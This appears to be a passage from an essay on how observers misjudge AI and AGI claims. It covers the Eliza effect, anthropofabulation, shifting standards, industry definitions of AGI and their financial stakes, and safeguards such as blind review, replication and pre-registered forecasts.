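The trial was small and its tools are now old, so the 19% is not a reliable current figure. METR ran a follow-up but called part of the results "very weak evidence" because of selection effects, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI. Such effects are hard to avoid, because the programmers who gain most from AI have the most reason to refuse work that might forbid it. The original trial still shows a gap between estimated and measured times, and that finding doesn't depend on how good today's tools are.

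Users may also notice a gain without noticing the problems it causes for others. *Vibe Coding* cites data that the software firm Faros AI collected on 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual gains persisted, but bugs per developer and code review time grew several times faster than the gains did.

OpenAI's launch post includes several testimonials from companies that tried Astra early. In one, the legal AI firm Harvey compares Astra to a "discerning lawyer". A satisfied user's impression is weak evidence of how much work an agent has done, and weaker evidence of general intelligence, though these companies may well be right.

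### Seeing too much and asking too much

People have long credited computer programs with more understanding than the programs have. Researchers call this the Eliza effect, after a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned users' statements into questions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in R&D World, says language models are "preying on" this effect.

Observers who expect a machine can also mistake a person for one. In the 2003 Loebner Prize, a competition based on the Turing test, judges exchanged messages with programs and with two hidden people. Each person got a rating of "definitely a machine" from at least one judge.

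A subtler version of this mistake is to compare machines with an idealized picture of people. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation", which combines treating humans as the standard with making up how well they perform. For example, Business Standard's coverage of ARC-AGI-3 says that human testers solve "essentially all" of the games, which is true of the testers as a group but not of a typical tester. A reader who misses the difference will think that a model that scores 62.7% falls far short of ordinary human ability.

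Observers can avoid both mistakes by giving people the same task under the same conditions and scoring them the same way. If an agent loses track of a constraint halfway through a week's work, we should ask how often engineers do the same before we treat it as proof that the agent isn't really pursuing a goal.

### When a higher bar is fair

Enthusiasts often complain that sceptics raise the standard each time a machine meets it, and sometimes sceptics do. If someone said in March that no language model could learn the rules of an unfamiliar game, and in September that such games had never mattered, they changed the standard to protect their conclusion.

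A success can reveal that a test was weak, but an objection on those grounds is fair only if it would apply to any system that passed. In CEO-Bench, which simulates running a software company, a simple fixed rule earned more than nearly all the models. That is a good reason to discount earnings on CEO-Bench, and it applies equally to a model the sceptic favours. A fair critic should also be able to describe a better test and say what result on it would count in the machine's favour.

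ARC Prize's refusal to call Astra AGI passes this check. When it released the games, ARC Prize said that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and the games have had the limits it cites, such as fixed goals and predictable rules, from the start.

A success can be evidence of general intelligence without proving it. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is generally intelligent, that such a system would pass a certain test 90% of the time, and that a narrower one would pass 30% of the time. A failure would lower the sceptic's estimate to about 3%, and a pass would raise it to about 43%. A sceptic who counts a failure against the system must, to be consistent, count a pass in its favour. Likewise, believers can't consistently treat a pass as confirmation if they would have blamed a failure on the test harness.

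Observers can also lower their standard for AGI. Earlier in 2026, Brockman said he was "70 to 80% there" on AGI, according to R&D World. He expected AI to be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer within a couple of years. By September he believed OpenAI had reached AGI with Astra, a model that scored 59.3% on a test of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one of business workflows. Astra may have closed most of the gap, but he gave no way of measuring the 70% or the 100%, so we can't tell how much of the change was in the technology and how much in his definition of AGI.

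### Definitions and money

Before Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had already declared AGI achieved. His definition, which R&D World describes as modest, is an agent that creates a viral app worth a billion dollars, which then "kind of dies away". He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%.

Huang's definition of AGI is too strict about level of ability and too loose about breadth, so "modest" is only half right. Hardly anyone has made a billion-dollar app, so most people would fail his test. Yet an agent that could only make apps might pass it, particularly if thousands of copies tried and one got lucky. A reader who sees only the word "AGI" won't guess either problem.

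In September Huang again said that AGI had arrived, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Marcus objected that Huang "gave no evidence and no definitions". He offered his own ten-point definition and thought Astra met one or two of the points. Brockman wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". Because his claim doesn't specify which model began the era, it is hard to see what result could contradict it.

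Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, and it committed $30 billion to OpenAI's funding round in February. OpenAI sells access to Astra. Sequoia, which declared long-running agents to be AGI in an essay, invests in AI companies. Sceptics have less money at stake, but Marcus has built much of his reputation on doubting language models. Interests like these are a reason to check a claim, but they don't show that it is false. OpenAI's finding that a harness had held Sol back served the company's interests, yet ARC Prize's test later supported the finding.

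For years, OpenAI had a contract with Microsoft that depended on AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows it from 2019, when Microsoft's rights covered only "pre-AGI" technology. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is too vague to settle a commercial dispute. According to documents reported in 2024, the two companies had agreed on a more exact definition, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors.

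In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would now verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments and Microsoft's exclusive rights, so a positive verdict would benefit OpenAI and hurt Microsoft.

That arrangement lasted six months. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) published on 27 April, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products continues through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that the companies scrapped the clause.

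Some journalists suspected that OpenAI's deal with Amazon had a similar clause. GeekWire reports that $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion investment depended partly on a milestone redacted from the public filing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." This doesn't quite address the suspicion that reaching AGI would trigger a payment. But the question no longer bears on Astra, because Amazon disclosed on 31 July, five weeks before the launch, that it had invested the full sum, according to TMTPost's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*. Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026) notes that Amazon didn't say which milestones had released the money.

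So no publicly known contract with Microsoft or Amazon paid OpenAI for Brockman's remark in September. The end of the Microsoft clause also made it easier for an executive to welcome reporters to the AGI era, because the claim no longer has to be proved. Until April, a formal declaration would have gone to a panel, and Microsoft, with billions of dollars at stake, would have had strong reason to contest it.

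### Keeping observers honest

The most obvious safeguard is to fix the criteria before the result is known. The profit threshold in the Microsoft contract was exact and agreed in advance, but a company could reach $100 billion in profit with a narrow product that sold well. The contract's provision for an expert panel was too vague. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*, the companies named no members and published neither a definition nor any criteria. A good criterion has to be specific and measure the right thing, and people can settle what to measure only by arguing about what general intelligence means.

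Blind review helps with both the Eliza effect and its opposite. Reviewers would read transcripts of several agents and people doing the same job, without knowing which were which, and judge whether each kept to the goal and recovered from mistakes. Models have recognisable writing habits, so the reviewers should also guess whether a human or a machine produced each transcript. If they correctly identify 30 of 40, when chance would give about 20, the review wasn't blind. An editor can rewrite all the transcripts in one neutral style, but this may remove some of the evidence.

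Outside replication protects against selective reporting. ARC Prize ran Astra itself and published every effort level, so anyone can reconstruct where the 99.9% came from. Outsiders can't do this for OpenAI's internal hallucination test. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, found "barely any details about the evaluation" in the model's official documentation, according to TNW. Vincent Sunn Chen, of the AI company Snorkel, proposes a norm that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a published figure, which would take them almost no effort. However, replication can't fix a badly chosen test, and outsiders need access to the model, which the company can usually grant or refuse.

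Sceptics and believers can also forecast a test's result before anyone runs it. In the transfer test, for example, an agent that is good at software attempts a long accounting job. If a believer gives the agent an 80% chance of success and a sceptic gives it 20%, a success favours the believer's view by 4 to 1, and a failure favours the sceptic's by as much. If both say 70%, the test can't separate their views, so they should look for another one before spending money on it.

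Forecasts also make it harder for observers to forget what they used to think. But two observers can make the same forecast for different reasons. One may expect an agent to succeed at an accounting task because they think it is generally intelligent, and the other because they think its developer probably trained it on accounting. So they should record their reasons with their forecasts, and name another test where those reasons lead to different predictions.
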